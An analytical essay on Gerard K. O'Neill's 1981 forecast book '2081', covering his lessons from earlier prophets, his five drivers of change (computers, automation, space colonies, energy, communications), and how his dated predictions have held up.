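# How Gerard K. O'Neill forecast the year 2081, and what he learned from earlier forecasters

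## The 1981 book and its review of earlier forecasters

In *2081: A Hopeful View of the Human Future* (1981), the American physicist Gerard K. O'Neill (1927–1992) tried to describe the world a hundred years later. O'Neill taught at Princeton University and built his scientific reputation on the storage ring, which keeps accelerated particles circulating until physicists want them to collide. He also hoped to go into space. The National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement, lists him among the finalists in a 1960s astronaut selection.

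In 1969 O'Neill ran a seminar for physics students on space colonies, which would house thousands of people and spin to imitate gravity. Builders would assemble them in orbit from lunar and asteroid material. His 1976 book *The High Frontier* made the idea famous. He and his wife Tasha later directed the Space Studies Institute, a nonprofit that paid for research on it. So O'Neill already had a project to promote when he began forecasting, and space colonies are one of the five technologies his forecast is based on.

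The book has four parts, which O'Neill describes in a passage reprinted in *Gerard K. O'Neill's 2081 is now an SSI Kindle Book!* (Smith, 2017). "The Art of Prophecy" looks for lessons in earlier attempts to predict the future. "The Drivers of Change" covers computers, automation, space colonies, energy and communications. "Life in 2081" follows a visitor from a distant colony on a trip around the Earth, with O'Neill's technical commentary after each of the visitor's dispatches. "Wild Cards" covers developments at or beyond the limits of the possible.

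O'Neill was arguing against *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study in which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used computer models to project the future. Turney (2013), in *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, summarises the projection as ecological and economic collapse by the middle of the twenty-first century. O'Neill accepted much of the diagnosis. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The high frontiersman*, quotes him on a world "growing hungrier year by year" as its stocks of energy and materials dwindled. But he rejected the remedy, "a globally managed static society" whose limits would bind every later generation, and proposed leaving the planet instead. He often pointed to the economist Robert Heilbroner, who conceded that it would be hard to hold a society static without coercion close to totalitarianism.

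He was open about the values behind this. Carney, in *Wonders Are Many*, quotes him ranking individual freedom above wealth and safety, and adding that "after freedom – not before – I put the search for peace." He also thought people had a duty to study the future, because they had to choose the actions that would improve it. The book is therefore partly a forecast and partly an argument for action, and it is not always easy to tell which one a given page is.

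### The prophets and what O'Neill learned from them

O'Neill used the word "prophet" for any novelist or scientist who had described the future before him. Among the novelists, Jules Verne sent men to the Moon in a book of the 1860s, and Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) described a socialist Boston in the year 2000. Rudyard Kipling wrote stories about a world ruled by an airship authority, H. G. Wells wrote both novels and nonfiction forecasts, and Yevgeny Zamyatin and George Orwell imagined totalitarian states. The scientists included the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 proposed that people live in hollow spheres in space. O'Neill also included the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote both science and science fiction. Some of these men anticipated O'Neill's own ideas. In a 1979 interview with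 Davis, in *Gerard K. O'Neill on Space Colonies*, he credited Tsiolkovsky with much of the essential scheme for space colonies: solar energy collected outside the Earth's shadow, raw material from asteroids, and greenhouses.

The engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the old predictions of several well-known futurists, notes that O'Neill spent far more space than any of the others on why his predecessors had been wrong. According to Luu, O'Neill's main finding was that most prophets overestimated the effects of social and political change and underestimated those of technology. The examples are Kipling, Verne, Wells, Haldane and Bellamy. Bellamy's Boston illustrates this, since its people have abolished money, private business and political parties, but for entertainment they listen to concerts over the telephone.

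The finding clearly influenced O'Neill's own forecast, in which machines change but society stays more or less as he knew it. Bloomfield, who reviewed the book for the National Space Society, found some ideas about political systems but little about sociology or economics. Pethokoukis describes O'Neill's America of 2081 as a place where people still work at least three days a week, shop for groceries and live in family houses, while robots do most of the housework.

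Verne fits O'Neill's finding badly. The Christian Science Monitor's 1981 review, *Earth in 100 years as seen by a modern Jules Verne*, lists his correct predictions: a launch from Florida, a crew of three, a circuit of the Moon and a splashdown in the ocean. But he wrongly supposed that a club of Civil War veterans would raise the money privately. This was a social error in the opposite direction from the one O'Neill describes, because Verne assumed the institutions of his own decade would last and did not foresee a state that could spend on the scale of the Apollo programme.

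Genre is also a problem, because Bellamy was writing a political programme and Zamyatin and Orwell were writing warnings. Such books are about social change by design, so a reader who treats them as forecasts will find "too much social change" in nearly all of them, whatever forecasters in general get wrong. The century before 1981 also brought major political changes, including the end of the European empires, votes for women in most countries, and communist governments over about a third of humanity. The prophets seem to have predicted the wrong social changes rather than too many.

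O'Neill's second complaint was that scientists tend to overrate the chance of major breakthroughs and underrate straightforward development within existing knowledge. His example was Haldane. O'Neill also complained that past futurists had expected spaceflight to arrive later than it did. Many of them had, but this is a single case, and the speed owed a great deal to a contest between two governments. O'Neill knew this. He told Davis that Apollo had been "essentially one-shot", and that if its planners had aimed at manufacturing and living in space from the start, colonisation might already have been under way.

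### Cars, radios and the gap between discovery and use

The most useful idea in the review, according to Luu's account, is that a forecaster can sometimes predict a change without knowing the mechanism that will bring it about. Someone in the nineteenth century could safely have predicted the automobile even if nobody had invented the internal combustion engine, because steam could have powered it. But O'Neill thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to have foreseen radio, television and electronic communication.

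Verne's voyage to the Moon illustrates the first sort, though it is not clear that O'Neill used it this way. Verne fired his travellers out of a giant cannon, which would have killed them, but the forecast was still good because people wanted to reach the Moon and another way of getting there was physically possible. A prediction is of the car kind when the demand is clear and at least one workable route already exists, preferably several.

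Radio had no such route in 1865, when James Clerk Maxwell published the theory of electromagnetism that underlies it. O'Neill also concluded from this that the interval between a basic discovery and its application is "usually quite long". If he is right, most inventions of the next few decades must rest on science that is already published, which helps a forecaster a good deal.

Luu reports three intervals in support: 30 to 50 years from quantum mechanics to integrated circuits, more than 100 years from relativity to faster-than-light travel, and more than 50 years of nuclear power without "a profound impact". Only the first is plausible as a measurement. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, and engineers built the first integrated circuits in 1958 and 1959. The relativity example looks garbled. Nobody has travelled faster than light, and relativity appears to rule it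 out. Besides, O'Neill's book came out only 76 years after Einstein's 1905 paper, so he could not have observed an interval of a century. Either he was guessing about the future or the summary is inaccurate. The nuclear figure is puzzling too, since fission had been discovered only 42 or 43 years before 1981. O'Neill would have had to count from an earlier date, perhaps from nuclear experiments before 1932.

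Other cases are easy to add, and they scatter widely:

| Discovery | Application | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic theory, 1865 | Wireless telegraphy, mid-1890s | 30 years |
| Electromagnetic theory, 1865 | Regular radio broadcasting, about 1920 | 55 years |
| Quantum mechanics, 1925–26 | Integrated circuit, 1958–59 | 33 years |
| X-rays, 1895 | Medical images, 1896 | Under 1 year |
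| Nuclear fission, 1938–39 | First chain reaction, 1942 | 4 years |
| Nuclear fission, 1938–39 | Commercial power station, 1956 | 17 years |

Some discoveries did take decades to apply, but others, including the important cases of X-rays and fission, were put to use quickly. Even if the rule held without exception, it would protect only the early part of a hundred-year forecast. With a gap of 30 to 50 years, a discovery made before about 2031, and perhaps as late as 2051, would still have time to reshape the world of 2081.

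The radio case also makes the rule less reassuring than it seems. A well-read forecaster in 1881 had access to Maxwell's theory, and the gap O'Neill describes was already under way. Yet by O'Neill's own account that forecaster still could not have predicted radio, so having the science in the journals is evidently not enough.

### Haldane's *Daedalus* as a test

O'Neill uses Haldane as his example of a scientist who expected too many breakthroughs, and Haldane's best-known forecast is a reasonable test of this criticism. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, a paper he read to a Cambridge society called the Heretics, Haldane (1923) argued that the centre of scientific interest had moved from physics and chemistry to biology. Part of the paper is written as an essay by an undergraduate 150 years later, looking back. The student describes how biologists produced the first child grown outside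 the womb in 1951, and says that women now give birth to fewer than a third of all children. The essay also describes a newly invented alga that fixes nitrogen, escapes into the sea and turns it purple.

This is what O'Neill complained of. Nobody was close to growing a child outside the womb in 1951, and the first birth after fertilisation in a laboratory dish came only in 1978. O'Neill also thought scientists undervalue ordinary engineering progress, and Haldane did so too. He guessed that England might solve its energy problem with rows of metal windmills, storing the surplus as liquid hydrogen, but he put this four hundred years off. Windmills and dynamos both existed in 1923, and through ordinary engineering progress, large wind farms were feeding the British grid less than ninety years later.

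But the same paper contains an error of the opposite kind. Haldane doubted that induced radioactivity would ever be commercially viable. Sixteen years later physicists knew about fission, and in 1956 a nuclear power station began supplying the English grid. Haldane expected many breakthroughs in biology and few in physics, but the breakthrough that came was in physics. He also does not fit well among the forecasters who supposedly overrated social change and underrated technology, because the upheavals in *Daedalus*, though large, nearly all follow from inventions.

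On balance, O'Neill's charge about breakthroughs fits Haldane's favourite predictions, but the paper does not support the broader rule that forecasters should treat breakthroughs as less likely. Someone applying that rule to the paper in 1923 would have rightly removed the purple sea but would have had no reason to add the reactor.

### Clarke's two failures

In *Hazards of Prophecy*, Clarke (1962), whose work O'Neill quotes with approval, had already sorted prophets' mistakes differently, into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the relevant facts are available but the prophet will not follow them to their conclusion. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to prove that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print, and eminent scientists laughed at space travel decades after Tsiolkovsky and others had worked out its principles.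 In a failure of imagination, the prophet handles all the known facts correctly but does not allow for the possibility of a vital fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, which the spectroscope later revealed.

O'Neill's point about spaceflight is a case of failed nerve under another name, and his car and radio have close relatives in Clarke too. Clarke imagined showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Franklin. They would soon have understood an automobile, a diesel engine or a helicopter. A television set, a computer or a nuclear reactor would have defeated them, because its very components depend on physics that nobody had before the twentieth century. (Clarke added elsewhere, as The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* recalls, that even with the car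 the hard part was to imagine the parking lots.)

The two men drew nearly opposite advice from this shared distinction. O'Neill wanted forecasters to rely on known science and be wary of breakthroughs. Clarke thought that nobody could anticipate breakthroughs, and that no picture of the future could be valid without them. "The real future is not logically foreseeable," he wrote, after quoting the friar Roger Bacon, who in the thirteenth century had imagined flying machines and self-propelled chariots, more by faith than by logic. Clarke based his warning about breakthroughs partly on the case of Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone else to uncover the structure of the atom and made fun of people who hoped to draw energy from it. The first chain reaction started five years after Rutherford's death in 1937.

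O'Neill's and Clarke's advice can both be sound, because O'Neill's helps in deciding which individual predictions to trust, while Clarke's is about how much of the future such predictions can cover. Over a century, they may cover rather little. O'Neill makes a limited allowance for this in "Wild Cards", which includes nuclear annihilation, immortality and contact with alien civilisations. People had already imagined all three by 1981, but Clarke was worried about developments that nobody had imagined.

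The cautious rule may have led O'Neill to underestimate biology. Bloomfield notes that he knew about DNA and the structure of chromosomes but did not emphasise biotechnology. Cloning and a cure for ageing are among the wild cards, and none of the five drivers is biological. O'Neill may have applied the lesson he learned from Haldane a little too strictly.

### What the review can support

O'Neill's lessons are claims about what most prophets do or what scientists tend to do, and a review of famous forecasters can't show how common those tendencies are. Famous forecasters are a biased sample. People remember Verne's Moon voyage partly because it came so close, and they remember its Florida launch site better than its cannon. Dull forecasts are mostly forgotten, whether they were right or wrong. To test whether scientists overrate breakthroughs, one would need to choose a set of scientists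 without regard to how their forecasts turned out, list everything they predicted, and count how often they overrated breakthroughs.

Long-range forecasts are hard to score even with a careful count. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examined forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge, few came with a stated degree of confidence, and most had no simple baseline to show whether a correct forecast had been hard to make. Novels do worse on all three points. O'Neill's review can still show that certain mistakes happen, and a forecaster can check his own work for them.

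O'Neill also used his review of earlier forecasters to shape his own predictions. According to Luu, he did the opposite of whatever he thought others had got wrong. Earlier forecasters had underrated spaceflight, so O'Neill rated it highly. But by 1981 forecasters had seen the Moon landings and adjusted their expectations, so the fact that forecasters in 1930 were too pessimistic about rockets was not evidence that those in 1981 still were.

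Luu's main objection is that O'Neill never explains convincingly why his own predictions are of the automobile kind. The book does offer some answers. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer thought that O'Neill based every prediction on existing technology or on advances within reach, and the commentaries in "Life in 2081" give his physical reasoning for the visitor's trains, robots and domed towns. He had also worked on space colony designs for years. In the interview with Davis, he said that fewer than twenty Space Shuttle flights could set up a first plant for processing lunar material. He said of both the colonies and the earlier storage ring that "the numbers came out right."

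Those answers establish that the things are possible, but the car had more in its favor. In 1881 steam vehicles were already running on roads, and anyone could see from the horse traffic that people would pay for transport. In 1981 no one had lived in a self-sufficient habitat anywhere, and the Shuttle had flown once, a month before the book appeared. In a passage that Pethokoukis quotes, O'Neill concedes that colonies are "still on the drawing board" and then predicts that they will change the twenty-first century as much as the automobile, the airplane and the radio changed the twentieth. He considers the automobile and the airplane predictable, but radio is his standard example of what nobody could have predicted.

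He also relied on Clarke's maxim that whatever is theoretically possible will be achieved in practice, whatever the technical difficulties, "if it is desired greatly enough". The Christian Science Monitor's 1982 essay *A hopeful view* quotes the line with some affection, then observes that, judging by how little the government was spending, people did not desire space colonies very much. This is a serious difficulty for O'Neill in particular, because the maxim's condition is social and political, and he had concluded from his reading of earlier predictions that forecasters should expect less social and political change.

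O'Neill did see part of this. He considered computers the most certain of his five drivers because individuals and local organisations could decide for themselves to adopt them, while the other four depended on large-scale decisions. People bought cars one at a time, so this is a better test of whether a prediction is of the car kind than anything in his review of earlier forecasters, but space colonies, the driver he cared about most, fail it.

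## Five drivers of change and the forecasts drawn from them

For each driver of change, O'Neill, a physicist, worked out the limit set by the laws of physics, then used the technology's history to judge how fast people would approach it. He was more confident about changes that people could make without waiting for others to agree, so he ranked computers first. He had already seen people and firms buy minicomputers, pocket calculators and the first home computers this way.

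Automation does not fit well among the four drivers that O'Neill thought needed large-scale decisions. Driverless roads might need a government's approval, but a factory owner can buy a single robot, and the robots in his own story work in private kitchens. The adoption argument gives a reason to think that people will own computers, but very little basis for predicting what the computers will be able to do.

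### Space colonies, energy and communications

O'Neill expected space colonies to grow their own food, run on sunlight and turn lunar or asteroid material into goods for the Earth. Luu quotes him predicting "many space colonies" by about 2010, with more under construction each year. Luu also quotes his prediction that in the 1990s a fleet of spacecraft, fewer in number than the world's jet airliners, could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back. At a hundred passengers a flight, carrying 300 million people a year would take more than 8,000 launches a day. Physics permits this, but somebody would have to decide to pay for it. Strangely, O'Neill gave colonies about thirty years and a computer in every home a century, although by his own argument the computers were the safer prediction.

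According to Luu, O'Neill forecast that each person in 2081 would use six times as much energy as in 1980, which implies growth of about 1.8 percent a year. Between 50 and 95 percent of the supply would be renewable, though some coal plants would survive. O'Neill's favourite source was solar power collected by satellites and beamed to Earth. He dismissed ground-based solar power, partly, according to Bloomfield, because solar cells would have to cover Arizona, New Mexico, Nevada and Utah, at immense cost. With cells that convert a tenth of the sunlight, an area that size would yield roughly ten times what the United States consumed in 1980, so the claim makes sense only if demand grows by something like the sixfold increase O'Neill forecast. Ground-based solar also does well on his adoption test, since a household can put panels on its own roof.

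The communications forecasts mostly concern everyday conveniences. Carney mentions devices that carry electronic books. Manning's (2013) reader review, *2081*, describes families who buy most of their household goods online and visit shops for pleasure. The Space Studies Institute's 2017 description of the book, which Smith reprints, adds working from home "with all of the human interaction of going to a job". That description also uses the phrase "E Ink slate tablets", which didn't exist in 1981, so it probably makes O'Neill's gadgets sound closer to modern ones than his own wording did.

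### Computers

O'Neill predicted that every home would have a computer by 2081. He also thought that computers would threaten privacy, drawing on speculation by the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann and on Zamyatin's novel *We*, whose characters live behind glass walls. In the story in the third part of the book, the house computer hears anything said in any room. The visitor dislikes this but accepts it as "the price of perfect service", in a passage that Pethokoukis quotes. The family has the microphones because they are useful, not because a dictator imposed them. O'Neill was so confident that computers would spread because each household was free to adopt them on its own, and the listening would spread in the same way.

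O'Neill used physics to conclude that future computers must run at very low voltages. Whenever a circuit switches, it releases heat in proportion to the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage from 5 volts, the usual level for chips in 1981, to half a volt therefore cuts the heat from each operation by a factor of a hundred. Designers who pack more and faster components into a small box will eventually overheat them unless they lower the voltage. O'Neill could reach this conclusion without knowing what the components would be, which makes it a good forecast of the automobile kind.

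O'Neill relied mainly on Moore's law to forecast the size of computers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Forecasting from such a rate is called trend extrapolation, and it assumes that the rate will continue. According to the passage Luu quotes, O'Neill expected any major central computer of 2081 to have "at least a hundred million million words of memory" in a box no larger than a suitcase. That is 10^14 words, or a little under a petabyte if a word has 64 bits.

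The Cray-1, the best-known supercomputer of the late 1970s, is a reasonable baseline. Its main memory held about a million words (10^6), so O'Neill was forecasting growth by a factor of 10^8. That is just under 27 doublings in a century, or one every 3.8 years. Moore's two-year interval would give 50 doublings. Memory chips improved even faster in the 1970s, quadrupling in capacity about every three years.

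| Doubling time | Doublings, 1981–2081 | Words of memory in 2081 | Year the total passes 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 years (O'Neill's forecast) | 27 | 10^14 | 2081 |
| 2 years (Moore's 1975 rate) | 50 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2034 |
| 18 months (memory chips in the 1970s) | 67 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2021 |

So a forecaster who followed Moore's law would have predicted about 11 million times as much memory as O'Neill did. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because the Cray-1 was far bigger than a suitcase. If its cabinet took up fifty times the space, he was forecasting about 32 doublings in memory per unit of volume, or one about every three years. The forecast based on Moore's law would still be more than 200,000 times higher than his.

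Physical limits don't explain much of why O'Neill's figure was so low. If 10^14 words were stored in a 64-litre suitcase, each bit would occupy a cube about two micrometres wide, roughly the width of the lines manufacturers were already etching on chips in 1981. Doubling capacity every two years until 2081 would still leave more than 40,000 silicon atoms for each bit, so a shortage of atoms doesn't rule out that rate. Doubling every 18 months would require every atom in the suitcase to store more than two bits. O'Neill therefore had good reason to reject the faster rate, but not to choose a figure ten million times lower than the slower rate would give. He may have worried about heat, or expected progress to slow once the easy improvements were gone. Although he had just told his readers that most prophets underestimated technology, the words "at least" suggest that he wanted a figure nobody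 could call extravagant.

O'Neill's speed forecast is also modest, with better reason. He wrote that the machine would complete an operation in the time light takes to travel from the page to the reader's eye, and perhaps in a tenth of that. Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so for a book held at that distance he was predicting a billion operations a second, or ten billion at the faster rate. The Cray-1's clock already ran at 80 megahertz, so this was only about four to seven doublings in a hundred years. Luu allows for longer reading distances and gets a clock speed between 300 megahertz and 6 gigahertz.

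In this case he really was close to a physical limit. Light travels three centimetres in a tenth of a nanosecond, and no signal can go faster, so at that pace a signal could not cross a suitcase-sized machine within a single operation. Fifty doublings of the Cray-1's speed would require each step to finish before light had crossed much more than an atomic nucleus. However, the limit applies to operations done one after another. A thousand processors working side by side could do a thousand times as much in the same second, and O'Neill's figure does not specify how many processors there would be.

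Luu complains that many futurists took Moore's law to mean that every good thing about computers would double every 18 months. O'Neill instead gave memory and speed separate rates, and if he erred, it was by forecasting too little improvement.

### Robots, software and machine minds

Luu reports that O'Neill forecast fully automatic manufacturing in 2081. Bloomfield found, however, that the book mentions farms and factories only in passing and concentrates on homes and transport. In O'Neill's forecast, cars drive themselves, and a computer drives a recreational vehicle across the country. The Institute's description in Smith also includes shops without cashiers and carts that follow their owners and give directions.

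The most developed example is Arthur, the household robot. Manning describes a humanoid butler and kitchen help with a face that reminds the visitor of a panda. Such robots are precious in America but commonplace in Japan. Arthur carries luggage, goes down stairs slowly and carefully, and is programmed not to enter a bedroom without permission. It also understands ordinary speech, even from strangers. This was an ambitious prediction in 1981, when most speech recognisers had to be trained on one person's voice and had a small vocabulary.

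O'Neill thought the problems of software engineering and artificial intelligence were so hard that truly usable computers would need massive programming efforts as well as very powerful processors. Some of his evidence came from his own university, Princeton, where the library had tried to computerise its operations. He tells the result as a horror story, and reasonably concluded that the library could buy a working computer but not a program written with an understanding of how a library runs.

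O'Neill predicted that even with all that effort, the computers of 2081 would be vastly improved descendants of existing ones, without true intelligence or creativity. He stressed how different computers are from brains, though he considered a more human-like artificial brain a worthy goal. This prediction follows from his general advice to bet on straightforward development and distrust breakthroughs. It also matched the experience of 1981, when programs could play decent chess but could not reliably follow a children's story.

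The weak point in O'Neill's forecast is the distinction he drew between conversation, which he treated as something engineers could program with enough labour, and thinking, which he believed they could not program. A butler that can act on any spoken request has to work out what people mean when they speak loosely, which often takes common sense and knowledge of the household. A programmer can't list in advance every request like "the usual, but not so much this time". It is not obvious that a machine could converse this well with so little ability to think.

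O'Neill's view of AI also depended on his forecast that processors would improve slowly. If useful AI needs very powerful processors, a reader who accepted his account of how difficult AI was but preferred Moore's two-year doubling would have expected the necessary machines decades sooner.

He seems not to have followed up the point about software. In his next book, *The Technology Edge* (1983), he chose six industries that he thought the United States had to compete in. COMPUTE! (1984), a magazine for home computer users, lists them as microengineering, robotics, genetic engineering, magnetic flight, family aircraft and space science. The list keeps robotics and adds biology, but Luu points out that it omits software, even though O'Neill had blamed software for much of what was wrong with computers two years before the book.

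### The million-dollar family

O'Neill forecast that the average American family would have an income of $1 million a year in 2081. He extended historical trends and assumed that the five drivers would remove the obstacles that gloomier authors had identified. Average family income in 1981 was roughly $25,000, so it would have to rise fortyfold, or about 3.8 percent a year for a century.

How bold that forecast is depends on whether O'Neill adjusted the million dollars for inflation. The US Census Bureau's *Illustrative Projections of Money Income Size Distributions, for Households* put the growth of mean family income at about 2.2 percent a year between 1957 and 1977, after removing inflation. At that rate, $25,000 becomes about $220,000 in a century. If O'Neill's million is in 1981 dollars, he expected family incomes to grow much faster for a hundred years than they had in the prosperous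 decades after the war. Cheap energy from space and automatic factories would presumably have to produce the extra growth. If the million includes inflation, the forecast is unremarkable, because past growth plus price rises of about 1.5 percent a year would be enough to reach it. American prices were rising by about 10 percent in 1981.

An average also doesn't show how the money is distributed. Manning found that only an educated elite in O'Neill's 2081 seem to need work or be able to do it. Much of the population lacks the technical skills for a job and lives on public benefits, apparently contentedly. The three-day working week that Pethokoukis describes may therefore apply mainly to people like the visitor's hosts, a successful middle-class family. Widespread unemployment was one of O'Neill's more consequential forecasts about automation, but by Manning's account the unemployed stay in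 the background of the story. A country in which machines do most of the work could reach an average of $1 million with most families far below it. How far below would depend on taxes and benefits, which are political choices of the sort O'Neill preferred not to forecast.

### The visitor's letters

The visitor in "Life in 2081" is Eric C. Rawson, a young journalist from a group of colonies called Fox Cluster, who comes to Earth on family business. O'Neill follows each of Rawson's dispatches with commentary, so readers can enjoy the story and then check whether its technology, such as the train, would work.

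O'Neill supposed that pacifists had founded the home colony about twice as far from the Sun as Pluto to keep out of Earth's wars, much as the Puritans and Mormons had moved to get away from their neighbours. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so it is about 6,000 times fainter there than at the Earth, and every square metre of farmland needs some 6,000 square metres of mirror. O'Neill calculated that the mirror need weigh no more than the colony itself, and the figures are plausible. If soil, structure and shielding come to five tonnes for each square metre of land, each square metre of mirror can weigh about 800 grams, many times more than the same area of kitchen foil.

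In Pethokoukis's retelling, Rawson spends three months on a ship whose ion drive is powered by a laser near the Sun. He then takes a shuttle, a supersonic jet, an underground train and a driverless car to a domed Pennsylvania town with a Hawaiian climate. The train floats on magnetic fields in a near-vacuum and, according to Bloomfield, travels at 800 miles an hour. O'Neill's commentary covers details such as the dome's several layers of roof, which the town can draw back in good weather.

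Manning recounts how Rawson narrowly escapes a terrorist nuclear attack that kills 4,000 people at an African airport terminal, and how the Soviet Union survives with a largely capitalist economy. O'Neill's physics offers little help in judging whether either is likely. O'Neill describes the attack and the train with the same confidence, but only the train comes with calculations that readers can check.

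Stories also make forecasts feel more probable than they are. Rawson's first day in Pennsylvania includes the vacuum train, the driverless car, the dome, the listening house and the robot. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of existing by 2081, the chance of all five would be about one in three. Rawson also comes from a space colony, so the story depends on the success of a driver that O'Neill considered less certain than computers.

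### Wild cards

O'Neill considered how likely his wild cards were and what they would mean, but kept them out of the world that Rawson visits. He could therefore discuss immortality without including it in his description of Pennsylvania.

O'Neill's most carefully argued example is about alien civilisations. He imagined a species, the Primans, that sends out robot probes able to build copies of themselves from whatever material they find. After 37 doublings, one probe becomes more than 100 billion, enough for every star in the Galaxy on a low estimate. Travel takes longer than copying, but at one percent of the speed of light a probe could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, which is short compared with the Sun's age of 4.6 billion years. The probes watch every planetary system without revealing where their makers live. If a young civilisation begins to look dangerous, they build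 giant mirrors and burn its planet.

The idea of self-replicating machines came from von Neumann. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts how the physicist Frank Tipler used it in 1980 to argue that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist. He reasoned that nothing could stop self-replicating probes from spreading once they began, yet nobody has seen any. O'Neill's Primans are a way around that argument, because nobody would see probes designed to stay hidden. O'Neill used them to argue that a war with aliens, or even a surprise meeting, is very unlikely. His reasoning was presumably that the first species to spread its probes would have known about all the others since before they had telescopes, and would have no need to meet them on equal terms.

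The argument assumes that all the Primans want secrecy and keep wanting it for millions of years, which is a lot to assume about a species nobody has met. It also requires probes that can judge for themselves whether a civilisation is a threat, because they would be thousands of light years from home, too far away to get useful instructions. O'Neill left machines of this kind out of his main forecast, in which Arthur, in Pennsylvania, needs permission to enter a bedroom.

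## How the forecasts have fared since 1981

Most of O'Neill's forecasts are for 2081, but he gave a few of them earlier dates. Luu graded these in 2022 as part of his review of well-known futurists, whom he took from a Wikipedia list to avoid picking people by their results. He worked alone, read each prediction as written, and graded only those definite enough, and due early enough, for someone to mark them right or wrong today. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right. The business speaker Patrick Dixon did best among the futurists Luu could score, with 8 out of 79. Luu found only a few predictions by O'Neill that he could grade, all of them wrong, so he put O'Neill's accuracy at about 0 percent with wide error bars.

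### Space and solar power

Luu mentions four such predictions. O'Neill expected satellites to beam power to the Earth by 2000, a large fleet of reusable spacecraft in the 1990s, many space colonies by about 2010, and interstellar probes by 2025. No satellite supplies the Earth with power, although a Caltech experiment beamed down a detectable trace in 2023. The Space Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and fewer than a thousand people have ever been to space. In 2010 the only inhabited place off the Earth was the International Space Station, with a crew of six. The editor's note to the interview with Davis credits O'Neill with saying that 200 million people could be living in space by 2050, which would now require a remarkable 24 years. The deadline for interstellar probes was still three years away when Luu graded that prediction, but it has since passed. (The two Voyager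 probes have reached interstellar space, but they left in 1977, so O'Neill presumably meant something more advanced.)

Four misses are weak evidence about a forecaster, since someone who is right half the time will miss four in a row once in sixteen tries. These four were also not independent, because the satellites, the fleet and the colonies all needed cheap launches and failed together when launches stayed expensive. Even a strict reading requires judgement, since O'Neill's remark about the 1990s fleet could be a claim about capacity rather than a promise that anyone would build it.

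O'Neill gave other dates in *The COMPUTE! Interview* (Bateman 1984), three years after the book. He said portable computers would probably be a quarter of an inch thick by 1987, but tablets didn't get that thin until about 2014. He also expected Geostar, his satellite messaging company, to cover the continental United States in 1987, but it went bankrupt in 1991 after offering only a limited service. He thought household robots would probably be widespread in America within twenty years. The Roomba robot vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002 and had sold about a million by 2004, when America had more than 110 million households. So O'Neill could also be much too optimistic about computers and robots in his shorter-term forecasts.

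When Bateman asked whether his view of how soon space colonies might come had changed in fifteen years, O'Neill answered, "No, it really hasn't changed." He had become more optimistic about the cost, which he now put at seven or eight billion dollars instead of 200 billion, and he hoped that a group of companies would pay. The first item on Luu's list of common errors is failing to learn from one's own past mistakes, and it fits O'Neill, although he paid careful attention to other people's. The other errors are a shallow grasp of the subject, reliance on one or two big ideas, too much certainty (especially about growth curves), treating a technology as a cure for everything, seeing only its good side, and starting from assumptions with no evidence behind them. O'Neill can clearly be accused of relying on big ideas, but less so of seeing only the good side, since he wrote about lost privacy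 and nuclear terrorism.

His worst undated forecast is probably about solar power on the ground. Bloomfield quotes the book's claim that it "had always been uneconomical compared to other sources and would remain so." Panel prices have since fallen by about 99 percent. In 2025, the investment bank Lazard estimated that unsubsidised electricity from new large solar farms in the United States cost $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour, against $48 to $109 for new combined-cycle gas plants. The energy research group Ember found that solar power supplied nearly 9 percent of the world's electricity in the first half of 2025. O'Neill thought that cells would have to cover four western states, but modern panels on about 1 percent of that area would generate as much electricity as the United States does now.

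Lazard's solar figures don't include batteries, and a satellite in high orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, so O'Neill had a reason to prefer satellites. Shulman (2020), in *The High Frontier, space based solar power, and space manufacturing*, argues that O'Neill's 1976 book overestimated the benefits of solar power from space and underestimated the cost of settling and manufacturing there. Shulman adds that cheaper launches and better solar technology have since made the satellites more plausible. However, better cells also improve panels on the ground, which don't need to be launched.

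### What arrived early

Several conveniences from O'Neill's picture of 2081 were on sale within forty years of the book.

| Forecast for 2081 | Early example | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that hold electronic books | Amazon's Kindle, 2007 | Common, alongside paper books |
| Houses that listen | Amazon's Echo speaker, 2014 | Common, though most control only a few appliances |
| Shops without cashiers | Amazon Go, 2018 | Still rare; self-checkout is much more common |
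| Cars that drive themselves | Waymo's public service in Phoenix, 2020 | Taxi services in some cities; most cars still need a driver |

The entry for shops has the weakest support because it relies on the publisher's description in Smith, which dates from 2017. Amazon had already announced its first such shop by then, so the news may have influenced the wording. The listening house is in O'Neill's own words, and his visitor's unease about it is now familiar to owners of smart speakers.

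O'Neill also expected a computer in every home. By 2021 about 95 percent of American households had one, if smartphones count. He forecast that computers would run at one to ten billion steps a second. Desktop processors reached the low end of that range in 2000, when the first one-gigahertz models went on sale, and the fastest now run at about six gigahertz. Clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat. In what is probably his best technical forecast, O'Neill predicted that heat would force designers to lower the voltage, and processors now run at about one volt instead of five.

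O'Neill's figure of 10^14 words of memory comes to about 800 terabytes. Seven of the largest solid-state drives sold in 2025 hold more than that and would fit in a briefcase, so memory has reached his figure if he meant storage. But he may have meant the fast working memory that a processor uses directly. A large server has several terabytes of that, which would have to double about seven more times to reach his figure.

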